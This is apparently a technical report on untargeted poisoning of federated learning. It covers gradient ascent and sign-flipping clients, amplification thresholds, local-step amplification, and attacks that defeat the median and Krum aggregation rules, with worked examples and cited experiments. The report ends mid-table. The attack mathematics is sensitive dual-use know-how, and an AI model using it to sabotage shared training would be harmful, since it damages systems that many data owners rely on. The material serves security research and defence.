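# Gradient ascent and divergence attacks in federated learning

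## How federated training combines updates, and what an attacker controls

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each participant, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change to the model, called an update, to a central server. The server merges the updates into a new version of the model, and the cycle repeats. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name and the method that most systems still follow.

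Federated learning is designed so that the server never sees the clients' data, but this also leaves the server with no direct way to tell whether an update came from honest training. A malicious client can send an update that pushes the shared model in the wrong direction, making it learn slowly, stop learning or get worse.

### One round of federated averaging

The gradient of a model's loss is the direction of parameter change that increases the error on the training data fastest. Gradient descent trains the model by repeatedly computing this gradient and moving the parameters a small step in the opposite direction until the loss is low.

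Federated averaging, the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, divides this work among clients. At the start of a round, the server picks a random set of clients and sends them the current parameters w. Each client k runs gradient descent on its own data, often for several passes, and produces new parameters wₖ. The server then averages these parameters, weighting each client by its share pₖ of the round's training examples, and uses the average as the model for the next round. If the server relies on clients to report how many examples they have, an attacker can gain extra weight by reporting an inflated count. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes phone deployments in which a device might connect to the server only when it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi, and the server may proceed without the slowest devices once enough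 have responded.

The same round looks more like ordinary gradient descent if the client's change is written as an update g:

gₖ = (w − wₖ) / η

new w = w − η · Σ pₖgₖ

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of a step. If a client takes a single local step, gₖ is the gradient of the loss on its own data; after several steps, gₖ is the sum of the gradients along its path. An honest client's gₖ therefore points toward higher loss, and the server subtracts it. Some papers use the opposite sign. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) defines the update as the local model minus the global one and has the server add it, so its formulas need a sign change to match the ones here.

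Of the n updates in a round, f come from attackers, so the attacker share is δ = f/n, counting every update equally. The mean of the honest updates is ḡ. An attacker who sends −λḡ reverses that mean and multiplies its length by the amplification factor λ. Under norm bounding, the server scales down any update longer than a limit τ.

A client can oppose training in two simple ways. In a gradient ascent attack, it trains in reverse, raising the loss on its data, and sends the resulting update. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) calls these inverted-gradient attacks. In a sign-flipping attack, the client trains honestly and then sends −g, or −λg. With one local step on the same data, the two attacks give the same update. With many steps the updates differ, because a client raising the loss computes its gradients at different points from one lowering it. *PoCQ* (2026),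 a paper on defending decentralised training, notes that plain sign flipping does not change the update's length. A check on length alone therefore cannot detect it.

### Rules for combining the updates

The aggregation rule is the function that turns the received updates into one step. Federated averaging uses the mean. Robust aggregation rules aim to limit the influence of a minority of arbitrary updates. Three common ones are the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, which Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, and Krum, which Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. The last column below shows the result of applying each rule to five single-coordinate updates: −6, 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3.

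| Rule | What the server computes from g₁, …, gₙ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/n) · Σ gᵢ | −0.38 |
| Coordinate-wise median | The median of the n values, separately in each coordinate | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | In each coordinate, the mean of what remains after removing the largest and the smallest fraction β of the values | 0.93 (β = 0.2) |
| Krum | The one gᵢ with the smallest sum of squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours | 1.1 (f = 1) |

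Krum needs a value for f in advance, and its published versions differ slightly. When scoring a candidate, the original ignores the f + 1 updates furthest from it, while the version in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) ignores only the f furthest. Multi-Krum repeats the selection on the remaining updates and averages the ones it picks.

In practice, the mean is the most common way to combine updates. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, tabulated fourteen federated learning platforms from industry and universities. All fourteen offer federated averaging, and the table lists no defence against poisoned updates for eleven of them. Privacy is one obstacle to such defences. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, describe how Google trained keyboard models with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol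 that reveals only the sum of many updates to the server. The server can compute a mean from that sum, but it has no separate updates to sort or compare.

### What an attacker can see and do

Much of the theory assumes the worst case, borrowing from distributed computing the idea of a Byzantine participant, which may send anything at all, through malice or a fault. Blanchard and colleagues assume that Byzantine participants know the aggregation rule and every honest update, and can work together. A guarantee that holds against such participants also holds against weaker ones, but an attack that needs all those powers may be out of reach for someone who has compromised only a few phones.

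Any selected client has its own data and the current model, which the server has just sent, and these are enough for sign flipping. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, classes sign flipping with the attacks that need only the attacker's own training result. Other attacks use the honest clients' updates, for instance to compute ḡ exactly before reversing it. Chen and colleagues consider this unrealistic, partly because an attacker who waits to see every honest update has to wait for the slowest client, and may then miss the deadline for sending its own. A group of attackers can instead estimate ḡ without seeing other clients' updates, by each computing an honest update on its own data and then averaging the results. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how many clients the group controls and on heterogeneity, the differences between clients'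 data. Attackers may or may not also know the server's aggregation rule.

Colluding attackers can do more than share an estimate. Blanchard and colleagues describe a rule simpler than Krum, in which the server picks the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. A single attacker can do little against this rule, but several can defeat it together. All but one send vectors far from the honest ones, which pulls the centre of the whole set towards them, and the remaining attacker sends that centre, which the server is certain to pick. However, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) point out in *XFED* that controlling 20 percent of a million devices means keeping 200,000 of them in touch with one another or with a command server, which firewalls may notice. They define an attack as non-collusive if the compromised clients have the same aim, perhaps because the same malware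 infected them, but exchange no information while they build their updates. Simple sign flipping fits this definition because each client reverses its own g.

In model poisoning, the attacker controls the update directly and can write any numbers into it. In data poisoning, the attacker can only falsify the training examples, and the client's unaltered software computes the update from them. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate the difference with the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to x is always 0 or 1. False data can't make this gradient −50, but an attacker who controls the update can enter −50. Gradient ascent and sign flipping both need this direct control, which is harder to get because the attacker has to break into the device's software. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that in large deployments an attacker could realistically compromise at most about 0.1 percent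 of clients for data poisoning and 0.01 percent for model poisoning. These figures are judgements based on surveys and conversations with specialists, not measurements of actual attacks.

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system for Google's Gboard keyboard in which phones no longer compute gradients. They upload encrypted training data, and all training happens on the server in a sealed environment that can run only code published in advance. The paper presents this as a gain in privacy and efficiency, but it may also further limit what an attacker controls, because a compromised phone in such a system seems to have no gradient to reverse and can falsify only its data.

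An untargeted attack aims to lower the model's accuracy in general, while a backdoor aims to plant a specific error without changing overall accuracy. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels green cars as birds. They add that the two types can overlap, since an attack may spoil the model for most clients and spare a few. Even a small loss of accuracy can be worth causing, because the operator may not notice it. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe a hypothetical service whose model could reach 85 percent accuracy but reaches only 78 to 82 percent under attack. Its operator has nothing to compare that result with and may assume it is the best the model can do.

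### A few institutions or millions of devices

The same attacker can have much more influence in one system than in another. In cross-silo training the clients are organisations, typically between 2 and 100 of them in the survey by Avent and colleagues, and normally all of them take part in every round. If one hospital among ten is hostile, δ is 10 percent in every round. It is less clear how often cross-silo training is used in practice. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people with experience of it, many of them in healthcare and finance, and found that adoption remains limited. Shejwalkar and colleagues doubt that such clients would attack at all, because contracts bind them and professionals maintain their software, but this argument concerns only the likelihood of an attack, not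 the damage it would do.

Cross-device training samples a small fraction of a very large population of devices in each round. Daly and colleagues report in their 2026 paper that one Japanese keyboard model on Google's older system trained for 3,000 rounds of 6,500 devices each over 38 days. About 35.5 million devices were available at some point, and 8.5 million contributed, on average a little more than twice each. For an English model, the system made each device wait six days between contributions, so no device could have taken part in more than 8 of the first 5,000 rounds. If 0.01 percent of the sampled devices were hostile, a round of 6,500 would contain 0.65 attackers on average, and about half of the rounds would contain none.

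Many experiments place a fixed number of attackers in every round instead of sampling clients at random. Chen and colleagues calculate that, in a simulation with 100 clients where the server samples 10 per round, an attacker must control roughly 70 clients to have a 99 percent chance of getting at least 4 of the 10 places. A result at δ = 40 percent in every round may therefore require the attacker to control far more than 40 percent of all clients.

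### Slowing, stalling, error floor and divergence

Opposing updates can harm training in four ways, and a toy problem with one parameter shows how they differ. Let the loss be w²/2, so the honest gradient is w and the best model is w = 0. Training starts at w = 10, where the loss is 50, with learning rate η = 0.1. The attack changes the combined step that the server subtracts.

| Outcome | Combined step before multiplying by η | Loss curve |
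|---|---|---|
| No attack | w | Drops below 0.5 after 22 rounds and goes on towards 0 |
| Slowing | 0.2w | The same descent, stretched out: below 0.5 only after 114 rounds |
| Stalling | 0 | A flat line at 50 |
| Error floor | w − 1 | Falls quickly at first, then levels off at 0.5 and stays there |
| Divergence | −0.2w | Climbs from the start, doubling about every 18 rounds |

More training can make up for an attack that only slows learning, but it can't remove an error floor, where a constant bias cancels the honest gradient before the model reaches its best point. Some floor is unavoidable when attackers are present. Yin and colleagues proved that for strongly convex losses, meaning bowl-shaped ones like the toy example, no algorithm can reduce the error in the learned parameters below the order of δ/√s + 1/√(sn), where s is the number of examples per client and n is the number of clients.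 Adding clients shrinks only the second term.

Papers often use "divergence" or "failure to converge" for all of these outcomes. When Blanchard and colleagues write that one attacker can "prevent convergence" of plain averaging, the phrase covers a flat curve and an error floor as well as a growing loss. Avent and colleagues list convergence to a worse model separately from divergence. Graphs add to the confusion because they usually show accuracy instead of loss. On a task with ten equally common classes, a model that has learned nothing and a model whose loss is exploding can both have accuracy near 10 percent. Accuracy in the last round alone also cannot distinguish slowed training from an error floor, unless the experiment ran long enough for a slowed model to catch up.

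## Reversed and amplified updates under plain averaging

In the five-number example above, a single value of −6 made the mean negative, although the other four values were close to 1. A short calculation gives the exact point at which reversed updates go from slowing training to undoing it.

### The threshold for λ

Suppose the honest updates average to ḡ and every attacker sends −λḡ. The mean is then

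(1 − δ)ḡ − δλḡ = (1 − δ(1 + λ))ḡ

Let c stand for the factor 1 − δ(1 + λ), the length of the combined step relative to an honest one. If c is between 0 and 1, the server still moves the model in the right direction, but by less, so training slows. If c is 0, training stalls. If c is negative, the server climbs the loss. The change of sign comes at

λ = (1 − δ) / δ

which is the number of honest clients per attacker. A bare sign flip (λ = 1) therefore needs half of the clients. Attackers who hold 20 percent of the updates need λ above 4, those who hold 10 percent need λ above 9, and one attacker among 100 clients needs λ above 99. In the five-number example, δ is 20 percent and −6 is about 5.9 times the honest mean, well past the threshold of 4.

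Under plain averaging, nothing stops an attacker from choosing such a λ. Blanchard and colleagues proved that one client can defeat any rule that takes a weighted sum of the updates. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) notes that the attack is straightforward for a client that can see the other updates. The client subtracts their weighted sum from the result it wants and divides by its own weight. If it is one of 100 equally weighted clients, dividing by its weight amplifies the difference a hundredfold. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, use the same arithmetic for a group of n attackers among N clients. Each attacker sends (N · target − (N − n) · estimate) / n, where the target is the model the group wants and the estimate is its guess at an honest client's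 model. Plain reversal needs less precision, because any λ above the threshold works.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) came close to a direct test in *FedReview*. They trained a classifier on Purchase-100, a data set of shopping records in 100 classes, with 100 clients, 20 of them hostile. The attackers knew the honest updates and sent the average of those updates multiplied by −λ. The server selected 10 clients in each of 100 rounds and took the plain average of the updates they sent.

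| λ | c at δ = 20% | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 | 85.45% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 62.33% |
| 4 | 0 | 18.44% |
| 5 | −0.2 | 0.35% |

Accuracy collapses at the threshold given by the formula. At λ = 3 the average step is a fifth of its normal length, so a run of more than 100 rounds might recover some of the lost accuracy. At λ = 4 the model reached 18 percent accuracy, whereas a complete stall would have left it at about 1 percent, the level of guessing. Random client selection may explain the difference. Exactly two of the ten selected clients are hostile in only about 32 percent of rounds. The model improves in the 36 percent of rounds with fewer hostile clients and gets worse in the 32 percent with more. These steps cancel on average in the formula, but their effects on a neural network do not cancel exactly.

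Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, derived the same threshold and tested one value of λ on each side of it. They used 20 clients, 5 of them hostile, so the threshold was 3. Every client computed one gradient in every round. At λ = 0.5, where c is 0.625, accuracy fell from 97.13 to 96.16 percent on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 82.35 to 81.22 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. At λ = 100, it fell to about 10 percent on both, the accuracy of random guessing among ten classes.

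Plain averaging is worth studying partly because it is so common. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) gives another reason, which is that an attack that fails against the mean is unlikely to seriously threaten more robust rules. Small reversed updates are an exception. In experiments by Li and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the attack with λ = 0.5 lowered accuracy by about one point under the mean, but from 78.78 to 44.42 percent under the coordinate-wise median.

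### A worked example, with step size and momentum

On the earlier toy loss w²/2, which has curvature 1, a server with step size η = 0.5 multiplies the error (the distance from the optimum) by 1 − ηc each round. In the table, δ = 20 percent.

| λ | c | The error after each round | Rounds for a hundredfold change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 | × 0.5 | 7 (falls) |
| 1 | 0.6 | × 0.7 | 13 (falls) |
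| 3 | 0.2 | × 0.9 | 44 (falls) |
| 3.9 | 0.02 | × 0.99 | 459 (falls) |
| 4 | 0 | × 1 | Never |
| 9 | −1 | × 1.5 | 12 (grows) |

The delay rises steeply just below the threshold. Going from λ = 3 to λ = 3.9 multiplies the training time by about ten, and an operator limited to 100 rounds would have trouble telling the run at λ = 3.9 from a stalled one. The operator may also be unable to add rounds. Wang and colleagues study systems with local differential privacy, in which each client adds noise to what it sends and has a limited privacy budget. Once a failed run has used up the clients' budgets, the server cannot easily ask them to train again.

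Below the threshold, the attack has the same effect as lowering the step size from η to ηc. An operator who knew c could cancel this effect by raising the step size. At λ = 1, a step size of 0.83 restores the original factor of 0.5. But this is risky at larger λ. At λ = 3 the operator would need a step size of 2.5, and if the attackers then behaved honestly for a round, the model would overshoot the optimum and end up 1.5 times as far from it as before.

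Above the threshold, no positive step size makes the error shrink. A smaller step only slows the growth. At λ = 9, cutting η from 0.5 to 0.05 means the error takes 95 rounds to grow a hundredfold instead of 12. The same holds for a quadratic loss with many parameters. Each round multiplies the error along a direction with curvature h by 1 − ηhc. Because c has the same sign in every direction, the error grows in all of them, and it grows fastest where the curvature is highest.

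*Resilience in Online Federated Learning* (Lari, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) analyses a linear regression task in which attackers sometimes add zero-mean random noise to the models they send. This noise does not change the average direction of training, so the model still converges on average if the step size stays below the usual limit of 2 divided by the largest curvature. The attack leaves an error floor that is lowest at an intermediate step size, whereas steady reversal above the threshold has no such best setting. An intermediate step probably works best against the noise because the noise enters the model at full strength whatever the step size. A small step corrects it too slowly, while a large one lets in more noise from the data.

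Many servers also use momentum, which carries part of each step over into later rounds. In one common form, the server keeps a running sum m, updates it to βm plus the new combined step, and moves the model by −ηm. On the toy loss this gives

wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = β(wₜ − wₜ₋₁) − ηc · wₜ

If c is negative, the last term always pushes the model further from 0, so momentum does not change the threshold, but it does change how fast the error grows. With λ = 9, η = 0.05 and β = 0.9, the error eventually grows by 20 percent per round, compared with 5 percent without momentum. Some servers instead multiply the new step by 1 − β before adding it, which shortens the early steps. With this version and η = 0.5, the error eventually grows by 20 percent per round, compared with 50 percent without momentum.

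Below the threshold, momentum can hide an attack. In the first form, with η = 0.5 and β = 0.9, the error swings across 0 while shrinking by about 5 percent per round. This rate is the same with no attack, with λ = 1, and with λ = 3, because momentum limits the speed of training here and a shorter combined step does not change it.

### When attackers reverse their own gradients

The formula assumes that attackers reverse the exact honest average, but a sign-flipping attacker can reverse only its own update. If its data resemble everyone else's, the expected result is the same, but the noise is different.

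Li and colleagues tested unamplified sign flipping with the same 5 attackers among 20 clients, which gives c = 0.5. With one gradient per round and similar data on every client, accuracy on MNIST fell only from 97.13 to 95.19 percent. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 82.35 to 57.62 percent, a much larger drop than the single point lost under the attack with λ = 0.5, although c was not much smaller here.

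Noise may account for part of the gap. Each client computes its gradient from a small random batch of examples, so every update contains random error. An attacker who reverses the exact honest average shrinks the mean's useful signal and its random error together. Sign-flipping attackers cancel half of the useful signal, but their random errors do not cancel those of the honest clients, because random errors accumulate whatever their sign. If all clients' gradients are equally noisy, the ratio of random error to useful signal in this experiment is about 1.7 times as high under sign flipping as under the λ = 0.5 attack. The training schedule may matter too, because it lowered the step size after fixed numbers of rounds, which gave a slowed model less chance to catch up.

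Unequal data make sign flipping far more harmful. When Li and colleagues divided the data so that clients had no examples of some classes, the same attack reduced accuracy from 96.70 to 18.18 percent on MNIST and from 81.15 to 26.48 percent on CIFAR-10. Reversing the exact honest average at λ = 0.5 still reduced accuracy by less than two points on either dataset. This is probably because sign flipping makes the server minimise the honest clients' loss minus the attackers' loss. If the attackers hold 60 percent of the images of the digit 7, for example, their reversed updates outweigh what the honest clients teach the model from the other 40 percent, and the model unlearns the digit even though only a quarter of the clients are hostile.

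Other experiments are harder to compare with the formula. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) describes the unamplified flip as a strong attack that causes a significant drop in accuracy if the server excludes none of the attackers. In *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (2022), Gupta, Luo and colleagues found that the accuracy of federated averaging declined as the hostile share of 40 clients rose from 12.5 to 47.5 percent. But at most five of the hostile clients flipped signs, while the others added noise or falsified labels. The sign flippers would have shortened the average step by no more than a quarter, so they cannot explain the whole decline.

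Amplification makes up for a small number of attackers but makes them easier to notice. In the tests in *RSA* (2018), plain averaging failed at λ = 4 with both four and eight attackers. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (2025) notes that a larger factor is meant to do more harm but also makes the attacker easier to remove over time.

### Amplification by local steps

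When clients take more than one local step, gradient ascent can produce a large update without the attacker multiplying it by a scaling factor. The attacker's gradients grow as its local model moves away from the optimum, while an honest client's gradients shrink as its model approaches the optimum.

Suppose each client takes ten local steps of size 0.1 on the toy loss, and the server averages the resulting models. Each honest step multiplies w by 0.9, so ten steps multiply it by 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, a change of about −0.65 times its starting value. A sign flipper trains in the same way but reports a change of +0.65, so sign flippers still need to make up half of the clients to cancel all progress. Each ascending step multiplies w by 1.1, so ten steps multiply it by 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59, a change of about +1.59. This update is 2.45 times as long as an honest one, so ascending clients cancel all progress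 once they make up 1/(1 + 2.45), or about 29 percent, of the total.

| Local steps of size 0.1 | Honest move | Ascending move | Effective λ | Share that cancels progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | +0.10 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 5 | −0.41 | +0.61 | 1.5 | 40% |
| 10 | −0.65 | +1.59 | 2.4 | 29% |
| 20 | −0.88 | +5.73 | 6.5 | 13% |
| 50 | −0.99 | +116 | 117 | 0.8% |

Let s be the number of local steps times their size times the curvature. With many small steps, the honest move approaches 1 − e⁻ˢ of the distance to the optimum and the ascending move approaches eˢ − 1, so the effective λ is eˢ. Local training that brings an honest client closer to its optimum therefore also makes an ascending client more powerful. Even below the cancelling share, ascending clients slow training considerably. With ten local steps and 20 percent of clients ascending, reducing the error a hundredfold takes 21 rounds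 instead of 5.

The last row of the table shows the direction of the effect but doesn't predict what would happen in a neural network, because a quadratic loss gets steeper without limit and a real loss may not. Still, the experiments by Li and colleagues show a large difference between one local step and many. In their version of federated averaging, clients took 50 local steps at an initial step size of 0.1, and the attackers reversed every step. The paper also calls this sign flipping, but this report calls it gradient ascent.

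| Training with 25% attackers and similar data | MNIST, before and after the attack | CIFAR-10, before and after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient per round, sign flipped | 97.13% → 95.19% | 82.35% → 57.62% |
| 50 local steps per round, each reversed | 98.13% → 11.35% | 80.19% → 10.00% |

The first version also ran for 6,000 rounds and the second for only 600, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. But fewer rounds cannot explain the result, since 600 rounds without an attack were enough for good accuracy on both data sets.

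Kerkouche, Ács and Castelluccia (2020), in *Federated Learning in Adversarial Settings*, combine ascent with collusion and explicit amplification. In their gradient ascent attack, the attackers pool their data into one set D and each repeats the local step

w ← w + η_adv · ∇f(D; w)

where f is the loss. All of them send exactly the same update. Pooling makes their gradient less noisy and closer to the one that honest clients would compute. The attackers choose η_adv to outweigh the honest updates, and the paper expects the attack to work best when there are many attackers or when their data resemble those of the honest clients.

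In the tests, the server selected 100 of 1,000 clients per round for 100 rounds. On MNIST, clients took 30 local steps and η_adv was 10. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, they took 5 steps and η_adv was 20. Plain averaging failed to converge on either data set when 10 percent of clients were attackers, and according to the text, even one attacker was enough to prevent convergence.

One attacker in 100 needs λ above 99. On MNIST the boost is only 10, so local ascent has to lengthen the update by about another factor of ten. This is plausible, since 30 steps of size 0.1 on the toy loss give a factor of 17. On IMDB the ascent would have to contribute a factor of five in only 5 steps, where the toy loss gives 1.5. This discrepancy may be due to how the attackers applied η_adv. The paper defines it as the size of each local step, but describes the experiments as scaling up the update. The two are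 equivalent with one local step, but with several, increasing the step size does far more damage. The results mark failure only with a dash, so they do not show whether the model stalled or diverged.

Wang and colleagues apply the same idea to training with local differential privacy in their Local Loss Reversal Attack, in which attackers negate the loss throughout local training. In two of the three systems they study, honest clients also clip each example's gradient to a maximum length C and add noise. If an attacker clips too, each local step moves the model by at most C times the step size, apart from the noise, so the attacker's update can no longer grow exponentially. But clipping happens in the client's own software, and an attacker who controls that software can skip both the clipping and the noise, which Wang and colleagues say amplifies the attack significantly. A limit enforced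 by the server is harder to avoid, although attackers can adapt by shrinking the gradient-ascent update until it fits, a method known as projected gradient ascent.

### A divergence that the formula does not predict

A simulation in *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (Lari, Arablouei and Werner, 2026) seems to contradict the threshold. The paper studies conformal prediction, which attaches error ranges to a model's predictions. In the simulation, 40 of 100 clients were hostile and took gradient ascent steps on their own loss, scaled by 1.1. At this share the threshold is 1.5, and c = 1 − 0.4 × 2.1 = 0.16, so training should have been slow but successful, yet plain averaging diverged. The paper doesn't explain the divergence in detail, but its published settings are complete enough to check several possible causes.

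The first is noise. The model had 50 parameters, the step size was 0.025, and in each round the server averaged the results of ten randomly selected clients, each of which had taken one step on a single new example. With these settings, each round multiplies the average error by about 0.997. Gradients from single examples are very noisy, which offsets about a third of the progress in the squared error. The expected squared error still shrinks by roughly 0.4 percent per round, so after the 1,000 rounds of the paper's basic setup it should be a few percent of its starting value.

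Random client selection does not explain the result either. At least five of the ten selected clients are hostile in about 36 percent of rounds, which makes c negative, but the steps are so short that the good and bad rounds average out.

If the clients' data are unequal, the attackers' updates could outweigh the honest ones if the attackers happened to have steeper losses. The variance of the input features, which sets the steepness, ranged from 0.2 to 1.2 across clients. The attackers' average variance would have to be 36 percent higher than the honest clients'. If the simulation assigned the variances at random, the chance of this is about one in ten thousand per run, and the paper averaged 100 runs.

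Two further explanations depend on details that the paper does not confirm. One is that the simulation left out a step of the algorithm. In an earlier analysis of the algorithm by Lari and colleagues, clients that the server has not selected continue to train on their own. According to the equations, a selected client then replaces its whole model with the server's before taking its step, which erases any drift. Without this replacement, each client would upload the result of about ten local steps on average. The ascending clients' updates would then be more than 1.1 times as long as the honest ones, and the share of attackers needed to stop progress would fall from 48 percent to just under 40. However, the paper's own method, in which clients exchange only a fifth of the parameters per round, remained stable in the same test. If the replacement had been left out, the attackers' unshared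 parameters would have drifted for even longer, so that method should have failed too.

The other possibility is that the client data were more unequal than stated. In a different experiment in the same paper, the average feature value varied between clients from −2 to 2 instead of −0.1 to 0.1. The wider range would make the clients' gradients differ enough for the expected squared error to grow by about 4 percent per round under this attack. But the paper states that the sign-flipping test used the original data settings. The cause can't be determined without the code or the loss curves, so the result is weak evidence that a factor of 1.1 is enough for 40 percent of clients to make plain averaging diverge.

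## Opposing updates that defeat the median and Krum

A server that replaces the mean with the median or with Krum removes the main weakness of plain averaging, because one client can no longer drag the combined step arbitrarily far with a long enough update. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, showed that a group of attackers can still make either rule step backwards. In their attack, inner product manipulation, every attacker sends −λḡ and the group chooses λ to suit the rule. (The paper writes ε for λ, and m and q for the numbers of clients and attackers, n and f.)

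### How a bounded error can reverse the step

The inner product of two vectors is positive if the angle between them is less than 90 degrees and negative if it is more. Let g be the true gradient and a the combined step that the server subtracts. For a small step size η, the loss changes by about −η⟨g, a⟩, so it falls only if the inner product ⟨g, a⟩ is positive.

Most early proofs for robust rules bounded something else, namely the distance between a and g. If this distance is at most D, then

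⟨g, a⟩ ≥ ‖g‖ · (‖g‖ − D)

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. With D = 1 and a gradient of length 5, the inner product is at least 20, so the loss falls. With a gradient of length 0.5, the inner product can be as low as −0.25. The gradient shrinks towards zero as the model approaches an optimum, but D does not, because it depends on the noise in the honest updates, and that noise remains as long as clients compute their gradients from random batches. Eventually D exceeds ‖g‖ and attackers have room to reverse the step.

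Xie and colleagues argued that a bound on distance is not enough to protect training, though they did not dispute the earlier proofs. Blanchard and colleagues' analysis of Krum, for example, assumes that the gradient is longer than a constant multiple of the noise, which cannot remain true all the way to an optimum. Xie and colleagues proposed a new definition of robustness, under which the expected combined step must have a non-negative inner product with the true gradient. This requirement is weak, since a rule that always returned zero would meet it even though the model would never learn.

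### Crowding one side of the median

The theorem on the median covers the worst case, in which there is one more honest client than attackers (n − 2f = 1). Suppose the true gradient is positive in some coordinate and all f attackers send values below the smallest honest one. The attackers' values come first in sorted order, which forces the server to use the smallest of the f + 1 honest values as the median.

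The theorem assumes that the honest values have the same mean and a standard deviation of at least σ in every coordinate. If every coordinate of the gradient is smaller in absolute value than σ/√(n − f − 1), attackers can make the inner product negative. With n = 25 and f = 12, this limit is σ/√12, or about 0.29σ.

The paper gives a small example with three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose mean is 0.1. Two attackers send −4 and −2, so the median of all five values is −0.1. The median is much closer to the honest mean than the plain mean of −1.14 is, but it still has the wrong sign.

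The proof has a small gap. It uses the fact that the smallest of h values lies at least s/√(h − 1) below their average, where s is the standard deviation of those values. The theorem replaces s with σ, but rare extreme values can make σ large while s is tiny in almost every round. Suppose each honest value is 1,001 with probability 1/10,000 and 1 otherwise. The mean is 1.1 and σ is 10, so the theorem's condition holds for 25 clients, but every honest value is positive, so no attack can make the median negative.

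For more ordinary noise, the condition is much stricter than necessary. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, the smallest of 13 lies on average 1.67σ below the mean, so the attack reverses any coordinate whose gradient is smaller than 1.67σ. The same calculation works for smaller groups of attackers, which the theorem does not cover. The calculation assumes that the attackers know the sign of the true gradient and send values beyond all the honest ones.

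| Attackers among 25 clients | Value that the median returns | Gradient size below which the coordinate reverses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11th smallest of 23 honest values | 0.11σ |
| 5 | 8th smallest of 20 | 0.31σ |
| 8 | 5th smallest of 17 | 0.62σ |
| 10 | 3rd smallest of 15 | 0.95σ |
| 12 | Smallest of 13 | 1.67σ |

On the toy loss w²/2, the attack creates an error floor. With 12 attackers and w above 0, the average combined step is w − 1.67σ, so the model settles at w = 1.67σ instead of 0. If the model was closer to the optimum when the attack began, it gets worse until it reaches that point. With 5 attackers, it settles at 0.31σ, where the loss is about 28 times lower.

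### Standing close together against Krum

Krum selects an update that has close neighbours, so it is unlikely to select a single outlier. But attackers who all send the same vector are at distance zero from one another. The theorem on Krum assumes the largest number of attackers the rule allows, n − 2f = 3, so Krum counts f + 1 neighbours for each candidate. For an attacker's update, f − 1 of those neighbours are identical copies that add nothing to the score, and the other two are from honest clients.

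The theorem assumes that the honest updates have the same expected value and makes three further assumptions:

- No honest update is further from the honest mean ḡ than the length of ḡ itself.
- Any two honest updates are at least λ‖ḡ‖ apart, which attackers can arrange by choosing a small enough λ.
- The number of honest clients, n − f, is greater than 2(λ + 2)²/λ² + 2.

Under the first assumption, an honest update is at most (λ + 2)‖ḡ‖ from the attackers' vector, so an attacker's score is at most 2(λ + 2)²‖ḡ‖². Under the first two assumptions, each honest update is at least λ‖ḡ‖ from every other update, so an honest score is at least (n − f − 2)λ²‖ḡ‖². With enough clients, the honest score is always larger, so Krum selects −λḡ and the model moves backwards.

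The condition on the number of clients is sufficient but far from necessary. It requires at least 21 honest clients and 18 attackers at λ = 1, and at least 885 and 882 at λ = 0.1. In practice, short vectors work best against Krum, even though the condition requires the largest groups for them. The proof is loose because it covers the case where honest updates are only λ‖ḡ‖ apart, while noisy updates are usually much further apart.

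In the paper's example, six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.217, and three attackers each send −0.1. Krum scores each value by adding up the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours, so each attacker's score is 0 + 0 + 0.1² + 0.12² = 0.0244.

| Value | −0.1 (three times) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.0244 | 0.0304 | 0.0436 | 0.1060 | 0.1440 | 0.2160 | 0.4320 |

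Krum selects −0.1, although the example breaks all three assumptions. The value 0.5 is too far from the mean, 0 and 0.02 are too close together, and there are only 6 honest clients, while the theorem requires 59. Krum would select any value the attackers share between −0.04 and −0.22, but below −0.22 their two honest neighbours are so far away that it selects 0.14 instead.

### The 2019 experiment

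Xie and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, each of which computed one gradient per round from a batch of 50 images. After training had made some progress, attackers replaced a random 12 of the 25 gradients in each round under the median, or 11 under Krum. These are the largest numbers the two rules allow.

The last column of the table gives the factor c = 1 − δ(1 + λ) for plain averaging with the same number of attackers. It is a calculation, not a result from the experiment.

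| Rule | λ | Result | c under plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 12 attackers | 10 | Training fails | −4.28 |
| | 0.1 | Training fails | 0.47 |
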